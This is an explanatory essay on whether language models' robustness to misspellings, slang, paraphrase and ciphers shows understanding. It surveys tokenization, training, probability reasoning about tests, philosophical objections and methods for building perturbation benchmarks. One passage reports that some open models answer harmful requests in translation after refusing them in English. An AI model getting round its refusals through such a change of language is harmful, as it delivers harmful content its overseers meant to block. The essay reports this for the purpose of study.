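# Does robustness to misspellings and paraphrase show that a language model understands?

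## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People type questions with misspellings, in slang, or in wording nobody has used before, and the models still usually answer correctly. One explanation is that the model works out what a question means, so spelling and phrasing matter little. Another is that its training text contained so many misspellings and rewordings that little a user types is new to it. Both explanations predict a right answer most of the time, so finding evidence that favours one over the other takes some care.

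Take a question whose answer is "cygnet", in five versions:

| Version | Text | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | What do you call a young swan? | – | – |
| Typos | Waht do yiu cal a youneg swan? | Letters inside four words | Word order, grammar, most letters |
| Slang | yo whats the word for a lil baby swan | Vocabulary, punctuation, tone | The request, the word "swan" |
| Paraphrase | Which word means a swan that has not yet grown up? | Nearly all the words, the sentence structure | Standard spelling and grammar |
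| Cipher | Xibu ep zpv dbmm b zpvoh txbo? | Every letter (each moves one place along the alphabet) | Word lengths, spaces, repeated letters |

The *surface form* of a text is its spelling, wording and grammar. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a text, made to test whether the model's answer changes. The four rewritten versions above are *meaning-preserving* perturbations, because the right answer is still "cygnet". Replacing "young" with "male" is a *meaning-changing* perturbation, because the right answer becomes "cob". A model has *surface-form robustness* if it gives the same correct answer under meaning-preserving perturbations. One possible explanation of that robustness, other than understanding, is *pattern coverage*, which means that the model succeeds because its training data included similar forms, without using the meaning.

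*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of typing error, and the typo line contains one of each: reordering ("waht"), substitution ("yiu"), deletion ("cal") and insertion ("youneg"). Real users' writing varies in many more ways. For *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), native speakers prepared altered versions of 40 easy questions in five languages. The alterations included ordinary typos, the use of foreign keyboards, search keywords in place of a sentence, letters repeated for emphasis, non-native speakers' grammar mistakes, dialect words and old spellings.

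Misspelling or paraphrasing a text doesn't always preserve its meaning, so someone has to judge whether a given edit does. One wrong letter turns "swan" into "swam", and swapping two letters turns "from" into "form". Paraphrases can also shift the meaning slightly. A "lil baby swan" is probably a bit younger than a "young swan", though not by enough to change the answer.

### How text reaches the model

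Most language models process text as *tokens*, each a word or piece of a word, rather than as letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. Most tokenizers learn where to cut through byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes (roughly, single characters), finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To cut a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, the list of values it computes with.

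In an example from Tsuji and colleagues, "young" is one token, but the misspelling "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". The numbers that represent these two tokens don't link them to "young", so the model has to make that connection in its later processing, from the combination of pieces and the rest of the sentence. *LiteToken* (2026) gives a harder case, in which "assembly" is a single token but "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly". The fragment "sembly" is so rare in training text that the model has had little chance to learn anything about it.

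A common enough typo is an exception. A tokenizer built from web text full of "teh" may well give that string its own token, as Altıntaş and colleagues point out. Handling "teh" correctly is then a small example of pattern coverage and shows very little about understanding, since "teh" is in effect one more word meaning "the".

Part of handling misspellings is mapping several token sequences to one word, and a model has to do this for correctly spelled text too. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, ran "strawberry" through GPT-4's tokenizer with different capitals, leading spaces and punctuation marks, and counted 22 distinct tokens across the variants. Any model that uses this tokenizer has to learn from data that all these sequences stand for the same word.

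A typo can hurt a model's performance both through the wrong letter and through the unfamiliar way the word is then split into tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the second effect alone by leaving the text unchanged and moving only the token boundaries, so that the models received splits they had never met in training. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% when every character was its own token. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept only 73.1% and 62.0%. Unfamiliar splits therefore reduce performance even when the spelling is perfect, by an amount that varies a lot from model to model. The result also counts against the crudest form of pattern coverage, in which a model can handle only the token sequences it has already seen, because Qwen had seen none of these splits and still kept most of its performance.

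Tsuji and colleagues used a similar control. They asked models to name a word from its dictionary definition ("a young swan" for "cygnet") and kept only the definitions that each model got right. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most to the answer. To separate the model's internal response to the typo from its response to the split, they compared the misspelled "youneg", split into "you / neg", with the correctly spelled "young", split into the same number of tokens as "y / oung". A single insertion lowered accuracy from 100% to 86% for the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 93% for the 9-billion version and 95% for the 27-billion version. This test is harsher than random typos would be, because it targets the most important word.

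The tokenizer also affects robustness. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture, dataset and starting values but different tokenizers. On average over all kinds of perturbation, the models lost 24% of their clean accuracy. The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer, which limits how many ways the same word can be tokenized, lost 17%. A model that worked directly on bytes lost 4% on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11%. In a side experiment with one tokenizer and three model sizes, the largest model was more accurate on clean text but only slightly more robust, with typos and similar noise as the main exception. Some robustness therefore comes from how the tokenizer splits words, and a robustness score can't be treated as a measure of comprehension without accounting for that.

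### The two stages of training

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge and varied collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, including errors and toxicity. The second stage, *post-training*, is meant to correct this. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. People rank alternative answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. *Safety training* is the part of post-training that teaches the model,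 among other things, to refuse harmful requests.

Few developers publish what goes into each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give the figures for its open models in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other material. Supervised fine-tuning for the chat version used about 2.15 million prompts, of which about 110,000, or 5%, came from safety datasets. If the average example were a thousand tokens long, the fine-tuning set would be less than a thousandth the size of the pretraining text. Similarly, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on experiments from 2023, reports that about 5% refusal examples are often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

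"Smaller" here means less text and less varied text, but not always much less computing. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of computing to use for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% to 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so not every ability should be credited to pretraining. But most of the misspellings, dialects and rewordings in a model's training data are in the pretraining text, while its refusals are trained on a far narrower set of examples. Those refusals may not extend to every form of a request that the model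 can process. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found several open models that answer harmful requests in translation after refusing them in English.

The two stages also respond differently to damaged text. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models text that was correctly spelled but oddly split, the models treated it as misspelled and continued in the same style. A user who liked to host guests and asked for a recipe got back a line about "haviin gauests at your hoome". The reply is poor, but it is recognisably about having guests. Models with supervised fine-tuning answered the same kind of input in fluent English. Much of what the later stage added was the habit of answering well regardless of how the question looked.

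### What "comprehension" can mean

The least demanding sense of "understand" is reliable use of meaning in behaviour. In this sense, a system understands the swan question if it answers "cygnet" to all five versions and "cob" when "young" becomes "male", and if it does this across many questions. Anyone with access to the model can test this without looking inside it. Papers in this field often use this sense without saying so. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), for example, discusses how well models comprehend scrambled text, and measures this by their accuracy on questions about that text. It places that accuracy on a scale between the model's accuracy with the intact text and its accuracy when random letters replace the words.

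Understanding can also mean that something inside the model tracks meaning. If so, the clean, misspelled and reworded questions should produce internal activations (the values the model computes on its way to an answer) that are similar in some systematic way, and the question about a male swan should produce different ones. Testing this requires examining the model's activations, because behaviour is an imperfect guide in both directions. The base models that wrote "gauests" spelled terribly but had evidently registered the topic. A model that has learned "teh" as a word can handle that misspelling perfectly without giving any sign that it tracks meaning.

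Understanding also has a full philosophical sense, which concerns whether the model's words are about swans for the model, or whether there is anyone there to do the understanding. John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) is the classic case for doubting that behaviour could settle this. A person who follows a rulebook for answering notes in Chinese might pass for a speaker of the language and understand none of it. Someone persuaded by Searle will expect a model to pass every robustness test and will not take its success as evidence that it understands. Experiments with altered wording therefore bear mainly on behaviour and, when researchers combine them with measurements of activations, on internal states.

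### Why robustness came to look like understanding

In 2017, even the best translation systems handled misspellings badly. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, gave these systems damaged sentences and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. One German-to-English system, Nematus, scored 34.2 on clean text. It scored 3.4 when one pair of neighbouring letters was swapped in each word of four letters or more, and 10.7 on real misspellings collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners. A native German speaker easily translated a heavily scrambled sentence, while Nematus left most of its words untranslated. For some years, the usual remedy was to design systems to tolerate misspellings, for example by ignoring the order of the letters in the middle of a word. Cao and colleagues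 found that, by 2023, GPT-4 could restore sentences in which the letters of every word had been shuffled.

It is easy to see why people took this for a sign of understanding. They had compared systems with human readers from the start. The translation systems' failures seemed to show a lack of understanding, because those systems depended on the exact string and people who know what a sentence means do not. A model without that weakness looked as if it must have what the older systems lacked. The case looked even stronger because shuffling a word's letters changes its tokens so drastically that simple matching against familiar sequences ought to fail.

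Cao and colleagues were more careful. They thought the ability might come from training tasks in which a model repairs corrupted text, from an enormous body of text with errors of every kind, or from sheer size, but they could not tell which. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, lean towards explaining it by patterns in text. They found that only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus become confusable with another word when you ignore the order of the letters between the first and the last. BERT, an older language model, used the rest of the sentence to choose between such lookalikes, and chose correctly 96.6% of the time. The rest of the sentence was intact, so the figure is better evidence about English than about how any model copes with scrambled text. Still, the results suggest that scrambling destroys much less information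 than it seems to, and that a good sense of which words go together will recover most of what is lost. Pretraining on trillions of tokens gives a model that sense, which is at least partly knowledge of what the words mean.

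## Stating what a robustness result would have to show

People who take robustness as a sign of understanding rarely spell out the argument. In full it runs like this:

1. A system that uses the meaning of a question gives the same answer when only the form of the question changes.
2. This model gives the same answer when only the form changes.
3. So this model uses the meaning.

The idea that understanding should survive a change of form has a respectable source in the philosophy of language. In 1892 Gottlob Frege observed that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways. Someone who knows this should tell you the same facts about Venus whichever name you use. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, turned the idea into a test for language models. A model that grasps what a question refers to should answer it consistently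 across paraphrases and translations. Two wordings may differ slightly in meaning, so they had the model write the rewordings itself. If it offers two sentences as equivalent, it should treat them as equivalent. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 often failed to do so, even on simple facts.

Newer models do better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that the stronger models handle surface changes to a question well when the meaning stays the same, though every model gets worse under some kind of perturbation. It is therefore reasonable to grant both premises for a good current model and ordinary rewording.

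Even if every model that understands is robust, a robust model may not understand, just as a bird with feathers may not be a swan. Ohmer and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for grasping meaning, and they ask what they would have concluded if GPT-3.5 had passed their test.

The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. We would expect robustness from a model that uses meaning and be surprised to find it in one that doesn't. The argument's strength therefore depends on how well explanations that don't involve meaning can account for the robustness.

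The simplest rival explanation is a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a big enough table can reproduce any finite pattern of behaviour. A strict table has nothing to return for a misspelling it doesn't contain, so success on new misspellings rules it out. Approximate retrieval is harder to rule out. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that stores words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. "Kitty" isn't stored, but it shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator returns *chaton*. The same method would handle the misspelled swan question, since "youneg" shares "yo", "ou" and "un" with "young".

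Yetman replies that a system doing approximate retrieval compares the input with stored representations of its features, so approximate retrieval is a way of using internal representations, not an alternative to using them. That seems right, but Yetman deliberately leaves open whether a model's representations are about text or about the world. A system that represented only letter pairs, which are features of spelling, would be robust to many typos without using the meaning of any word.

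Another rival explanation is a *shortcut cue*, a feature of a test item that predicts the answer without the reasoning the test is meant to require. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified skin cancers from photographs partly by whether a ruler was in the picture. Blurring the photograph slightly would leave the ruler visible, so the system would look robust. A typo in a test question can likewise leave a verbal cue intact.

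### What a pass and a failure are worth

A small calculation makes the point more exact. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the model understands, in the modest sense of reliably using meaning, or its success comes from pattern coverage. Before the test we think them equally likely. The test consists of typos, slang and paraphrases. A model that understands passes with probability 0.95. A model with pattern coverage passes with probability 0.80, because its training text was full of typos, slang and paraphrases. After a pass, the probability that the model understands is

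0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54.

The pass raised our estimate from 50% to 54%. A failure would have lowered it much more, to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

The higher the ratio between the two chances of passing, the stronger the evidence from a pass. Here the ratio is about 1.19 to 1. We could also make an edit that changes the meaning, such as replacing "young" with "male", and check that the answer changes from "cygnet" to "cob". Suppose a model that understands passes this test with probability 0.9 and one with pattern coverage passes with probability 0.3. The ratio is then 3 to 1, and passing this test as well as the first raises the probability that the model understands from 54% to 78%.

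| Test (invented figures) | Chance of passing with understanding | Chance of passing with pattern coverage | Understanding after a pass, from 50% | Understanding after a failure, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, slang, paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| Edit that changes the right answer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% | 13% |
| Very unfamiliar form, such as a rare cipher | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% | 31% |

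As the cipher row shows, passing a test in an unfamiliar form is much stronger evidence of understanding, because pattern coverage would rarely produce a pass. But failing one is weaker evidence against understanding than failing on typos, since a system that understands might also be unable to read the text. Easy perturbations are mainly useful for identifying models that don't understand.

The 78% assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that once we fix which possibility is true, passing one test makes passing the other no more likely. That assumption is generous, because "cygnet" and "cob" appear side by side in lists of animal names, and a model that has memorised such a list may well pass both tests. The assumption is even less safe for many tests of the same kind. If the tests were independent, six or seven passes with a ratio of 1.19 would provide about as much evidence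 as a single pass with a ratio of 3. But even a thousand questions with typos mostly check the same ability, so passing them provides less evidence than that calculation implies.

The calculation also simplifies by allowing only two possibilities. A real model may use meaning for some questions and familiar patterns for others, or both for the same question. Nobody knows the true value of the figure set at 0.80, and much of the experimental work on this topic is in effect a search for tests on which it would be low.

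### Does fragility show a lack of understanding?

The invented failure was damaging because we assumed that a model that understands almost never fails. Critics of language models often rely on something like this assumption. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the critics' argument the "Robustness Strategy" and illustrate it with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor suspects that the student cheated or memorised the questions. Critics similarly argue that a model with some capacity should perform robustly on every task for which that capacity is enough. If the model fails on one such task, we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

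*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on CruxEval, a benchmark where a model has to predict a program's output for a given input. The study changed the inputs and, separately, rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour. Most models did a bit worse on the altered versions, while GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time, did substantially worse. One reading is that GPT-5.2 hadn't really grasped what the programs do, because if it had, rewriting them in this way shouldn't have mattered much.

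Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning in principle but object that the failure may have some other cause. Their objection rests on the distinction between *competence*, what a system knows or is able to compute, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to deal with slips and limits in human speech. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". Likewise, people who easily follow "The dog barked" lose track when a sentence nests several clauses inside one another, because they run out of working memory even though they know the grammar.

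For a machine, "what it knows" may beg the question. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, therefore define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour meets it. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can come between the two in a language model:

- *Extra demands of the task.* A model can fail when a researcher asks it which of two sentences is better English, and still assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. The explicit question requires an additional skill, which is to report a judgement about grammar.
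- *Too little computation.* One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars "because the ____ were too big". With few internal processing steps it preferred "jars". With more steps it settled on "glow sticks".
- *Interference.* Small models that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) can contain a general method for it and still give wrong answers, because answers memorised earlier in training get in the way.

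A perturbation that seems to change only the form of a task can also make it harder in a way that a human tester doesn't notice, as a dispute over letter puzzles shows. Models had matched average human scores on analogies such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?". Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, found that performance got worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original successes, answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list. Language models count badly without tools, and counting is a different skill from reasoning by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain why performance got worse.

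The same objection applies to typos, which can change a model's tokens much more than they change what a human reader sees. Grzankowski and colleagues compare models' failure to count the "r"s in "strawberry" to a problem of perception, because a model has no direct access to the letters.

People also make strange mistakes that nobody takes as proof that they don't understand. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Early and smaller language models often gave the same answer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against judging machines by an inflated picture of human ability, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". A critic who demands perfect consistency from a model but forgives lapses in people is making this mistake.

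Anyone who excuses failures on the grounds that understanding often fails to show must also accept less support from successes. In the invented example, suppose obstacles of this sort make a model that understands fail 15% of the time instead of 5%, while the figures for pattern coverage stay the same. A failure then lowers the probability of understanding from 50% to 43%, rather than to 20%, but a pass now raises it only to 52%.

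"It was only performance" could also be used to excuse any failure. Firestone gives two cases that suggest how to prevent that. In each, researchers identified a possible obstacle to performance, removed it and tested again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this might be because they are clumsy. When psychologists gave them a test that required no motor skill, the babies stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at supported ones, which suggests they had expected the floating objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but this might be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case for a real lack of competence.

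The same procedure works for language models. The experiments with correctly spelled but oddly split words did something similar. Nobody has yet identified an obstacle that would explain GPT-5.2's trouble with programs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* tested changes to the prompt that improved the other models' scores on the original benchmark but made GPT-5.2 worse. Until someone finds a change that restores its performance, the drop should count somewhat against the model, but less than it would if we knew no obstacle existed.

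### Rules of thumb that work in some places

Yetman argues that no behaviour can settle the matter, and gives the example of a commuter called Maha. On her way home from work, Maha has to collect her children from a school she has never driven to from there. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, but she could also have tried every road, or taken every right turn out of habit and happened to reach the school. If she arrives without them, she may still have had a good map but been stopped by roadworks.

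The right-turn habit is the important possibility here because it can look robust. It works from many starting points in Maha's part of town, so an observer who varied only the starting point would see it succeed repeatedly. It fails when someone blocks one of the turns or puts Maha in another city.

Yetman's example of such a habit in a language model comes from *natural language inference*, the task of saying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT, the older language model, had learned that if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the second probably follows. This rule works well on ordinary test sets but fails on pairs such as "The swan chased the dog" and "The dog chased the swan". On a set of questions designed to defeat such rules, BERT's accuracy fell well below chance, which suggests that it was applying the wrong rule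 rather than guessing.

Yetman concludes that robustness is always relative to a range of conditions, and that there is no universal limit on how wide the range must be. The word-overlap rule explains how BERT scores so well on the usual test sets, whether or not BERT fails elsewhere, but those failures matter a great deal if we want to know whether it understands English. Calling a model "robust" is therefore not very informative unless we specify the edits, the tasks and how far both lie from what the model met in training. Grzankowski and colleagues add that a question that differs only slightly from one in the training data might count as a form of *contamination*, the presence of test items in that data. A light paraphrase of a well-known question is hardly new, but nobody has said exactly how much novelty is enough.

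When the range of inputs is wide, behaviour can still make a simple explanation very unlikely. In one experiment that Yetman cites, researchers trained a small model on written records of moves in the board game Othello, with a quarter of all possible games left out. On test games drawn from the full range, 99.98% of the model's moves were legal, which a look-up table of past games couldn't achieve. This doesn't show that the model understood Othello in any rich sense, and Yetman concludes that researchers need to look inside models as well. Similarly, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) say in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that support for a capacity is strong when behaviour survives perturbation, the model represents the relevant facts internally, and those representations help cause the answer.

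### The sceptics' case

In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) suspects that language models in general work the way BERT did, by using complex rules of thumb that don't capture the structure of the problem. He distrusts benchmark scores for two main reasons. Public test questions end up in training data, and developers tune their models towards the tests that bring publicity. Moreover, a machine may not need understanding to pass a test that a person couldn't pass without it. In one of his examples, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of a fixed, public set of physics questions, but only 26% of new questions generated by the benchmark's software. He also cites Ohmer and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT changed its answers 20% to 40% of the time after slight rewording.

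Much of this evidence comes from models that are now several generations old, and rewording affects the strongest current models less. Some of it is also open to the competence reply, since irrelevant information or a new answer format can make a task harder. One of Fodor's cases is harder to explain away. BERT learned to solve logic problems almost perfectly, but when researchers tested it on the same kind of problems sampled by a slightly different procedure, its accuracy on the harder ones fell close to chance. The wording was no more unusual than in the training problems, and the logic was no more demanding. BERT had learned statistical quirks of how the researchers had sampled the training problems.

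Fodor's complaint about benchmarks also applies to robustness scores, because a set of misspelled and paraphrased questions is itself a benchmark. Once it is public, developers can train on it or on similar text, which raises the chance that a model would pass through pattern coverage alone. In the invented example, if that chance rises from 0.80 to 0.90, a pass raises the probability that the model understands by about one percentage point instead of four.

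When an AI system finds a machine-checked proof of a long-open problem, that is strong evidence against mere recall, because the system couldn't have recalled a proof that didn't yet exist. But we can't tell from the proof whether the system would give the same answer to a reworded question.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, offer a more basic objection, which doesn't depend on test scores. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers use expressions to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. They argue that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn these intents, however much text it is trained on, because its training data contains only the expressions.

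They illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable used by two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages and starts to impersonate one of the speakers. When the other sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply has suited similar messages before. It fails when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks.

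Bender and Koller don't discuss typos, but their octopus would do fairly well on a robustness test. If the islander misspelled "coconut" or described the catapult in other words, "Cool idea, great job!" would still be an acceptable reply. It is easy to stay robust to rewording when a vague answer will do. The bear attack is a better test because a useful reply has to fit the situation.

Unlike Searle, whose Chinese room is supposed to pass every test, Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive one. This makes their view easier to test, but it applies only to systems trained on form alone. They accept that training data linking text to something else could teach some meaning, and they count even the test cases in computer code, which pair inputs with outputs, as partial grounding. Current chatbots learn from human ratings and often from images,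 and some run code and receive the results. Van Duijn and colleagues think that such feedback weakens the octopus argument, although most of it still reaches the model as text.

Other philosophers and linguists reject the idea that meaning must come from outside language. Van Duijn and colleagues set out two of their replies. The first is that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Few people have ever perceived a quark or a prime number, and text is full of information about how such concepts are related. The second is that speakers can refer to things they have never met because they belong to a community that uses the words. We can all talk about the Andromeda galaxy, and a model trained on the community's writing might gain the ability to refer to things in a similar way. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a model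 trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) rejects the standards of "competence" and "grounding". Following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, he defines language as the totality of what people say and write, with frequency of use as its main organising principle. On this view, a model should be judged by whether it has mastered the relations between words, and whether it also has human-like understanding is irrelevant. This removes much of the contrast between understanding and pattern coverage, because knowing a language then consists of knowing its patterns well enough.

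Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a fact about a model's origins undermines a claim about its mind only if the two explanations compete. Exposure to many similar sentences in training explains where an ability came from, but that doesn't rule out understanding, since people also learn what "cygnet" means by meeting the word. Pattern coverage competes with understanding as an explanation only because it adds that the model succeeds *without using the meaning*, and counting similar sentences in the training data can't establish that.

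## Altering the test questions and scoring the answers

In the calculations with "cygnet" and "cob", a model either passed or failed each test. Real tests produce percentages, which depend on how researchers alter the questions and score the answers. Researchers usually choose a type of perturbation, generate the altered questions, check that the meaning is unchanged, give the model both versions of every question, repeat the runs to see how much the answers vary by chance, and then score the answers. A mistake at any step can make a model look more or less robust than it is.

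### Choosing what to change

The text a model receives in a test usually contains an instruction, the question, the answer options and perhaps a few worked examples. If several of these change at once, nobody can tell which change mattered. *Measured or Real?* (2026) ran small models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. One model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, varied in accuracy by 26 percentage points across the combinations. The number of examples accounted for 73% of that variance and the wording for 19%.

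Software can help keep changes separate. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a catalogue of 68 perturbations and a program that applies exactly one per call. The program's rule-based edits are repeatable, so two research groups that ask for "typos" can get the same typos. Without a shared definition, their robustness figures may differ only because their programs make different errors.

### Generating the altered questions

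Most typo generators make the same four kinds of error as the misspelled swan question. MulTypo, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, adds a model of how people type. The user sets a typo rate, such as one typo for every ten words. The program picks a word, favouring long ones, then picks a position in it, favouring those near the end and never choosing the first letter. When it replaces or inserts a letter, it uses one from a neighbouring key on the same row. It swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It leaves numbers unchanged, including number words like "three".

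Under these rules, the swan question might become "What do yoi call a young swsn?". Random noise might produce "Zhat do you call a young swpn?". Raters found 10 out of 15 English sentences natural when MulTypo had made the typos, and about 5 out of 15 when the typos were random. MulTypo also did significantly better in ten of the eleven other languages, with Arabic as the exception.

The choice of typo generator can change the result a lot. With seven typos for every ten words, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 solved 38.8% of a set of maths problems when the typos came from MulTypo and 12.0% when they were random. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because their training text contained similar ones. Keyboard typos are the better guide to what users will experience, but if this explanation is right, they are a weaker test of comprehension, because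 a model can rely on patterns it has already seen. Random typos are less familiar, but they can change the problem itself, for example by turning "15 swans" into "16 swans", unless the tester protects the numbers.

Real errors can also change a question's meaning. Zhao and colleagues also inserted word pairs from Wikipedia's edit history, and accuracy fell to 16.4% at the highest rate. Some of those edits had replaced a word with one that has a different meaning, so part of the drop may have come from the model correctly answering a different question.

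Researchers usually use a language model to write paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a typical set-up, in which a model was told to reword each question five times, preserving the meaning and avoiding negations. The answer options stayed in the same order. The model refused to reword 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language. That is too few to matter here, but refusals could matter in a test made up of sensitive questions.

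A paraphrase can also make the question easier. Asked to reword "yo whats the word for a lil baby swan", a model may well produce "What is a baby swan called?", which is clearer than the original. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases written by GPT-4o, which lowered most models' scores only slightly and occasionally raised them. The models may be robust to rewording, but GPT-4o may also have standardised the language or written in a style that is easier for language models to process. Romanou and colleagues couldn't rule this out.

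Researchers can tell the paraphrasing model exactly what to keep. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested models on dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. The rewording instruction listed the details to keep, including the numbers, the exposure time and the order of the options, and prohibited any new hazard or moral rule. This guards against added hints, but the rewordings stay close to the original.

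*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) controlled the type of rewording instead. In its framework, AUGMENT, a language model is told to make one of five changes at a time: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, or African American English. A paraphrase has to make only the requested change, preserve the meaning and sound like something a person would write. Human annotators checked 4,452 paraphrases against these criteria. When the requested change was a switch of voice, only about 33% of ChatGPT's paraphrases and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. Often the model had changed other words as well.

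Averaging over the five types of paraphrase can hide opposite effects. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms, but changed by only 0.12% over all five types together. When Chataigner and colleagues let the generators paraphrase freely, most of the output seemed to consist of formal rewrites and synonyms, so free paraphrase may be a poor test of how a model handles other kinds of rewording.

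Their largest effects need some caution, though. The accuracy of Gemma3-12B on abstract algebra questions fell by nearly 12% after a change of voice. The full experiment used automatic filters instead of human annotators, and in the validation sample people judged only 43% of the voice changes that passed the filters to be valid. Bad paraphrases may therefore explain part of the drop in algebra. The framework can also understate an effect, because it keeps the original sentence whenever no paraphrase passes.

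### Checking that the meaning survived

A perturbation can slightly change a question's meaning without changing the right answer, as "lil baby swan" does. The answer matters most in a robustness test, so Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. Of the cases they checked, 99.8% met this standard. They relied mainly on a judge model, which for the paraphrases was GPT-4o, the same model that had written them. People also labelled samples of the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted words.

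Other ways of altering questions do worse. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five students compared 800 questions with versions that a model had altered. They judged that the answer had stayed the same in 99% of cases on one benchmark but only 91% on another, CommonsenseQA. If the scorer still uses the old answers, a model that reads every question perfectly would appear to lose about nine points on those CommonsenseQA items, which is more than many of the losses that studies attribute to fragility.

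Checking thousands of pairs by hand takes a lot of work, so most projects rely on judge models and use people to check the judge. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), human verdicts on 1,072 pairs of reworded questions matched the automatic ones in 97% to 98% of cases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a stricter variant that keeps a paraphrase only if several judge models accept it. This removes a bad paraphrase that one judge wrongly accepts, unless the other judges make the same mistake.

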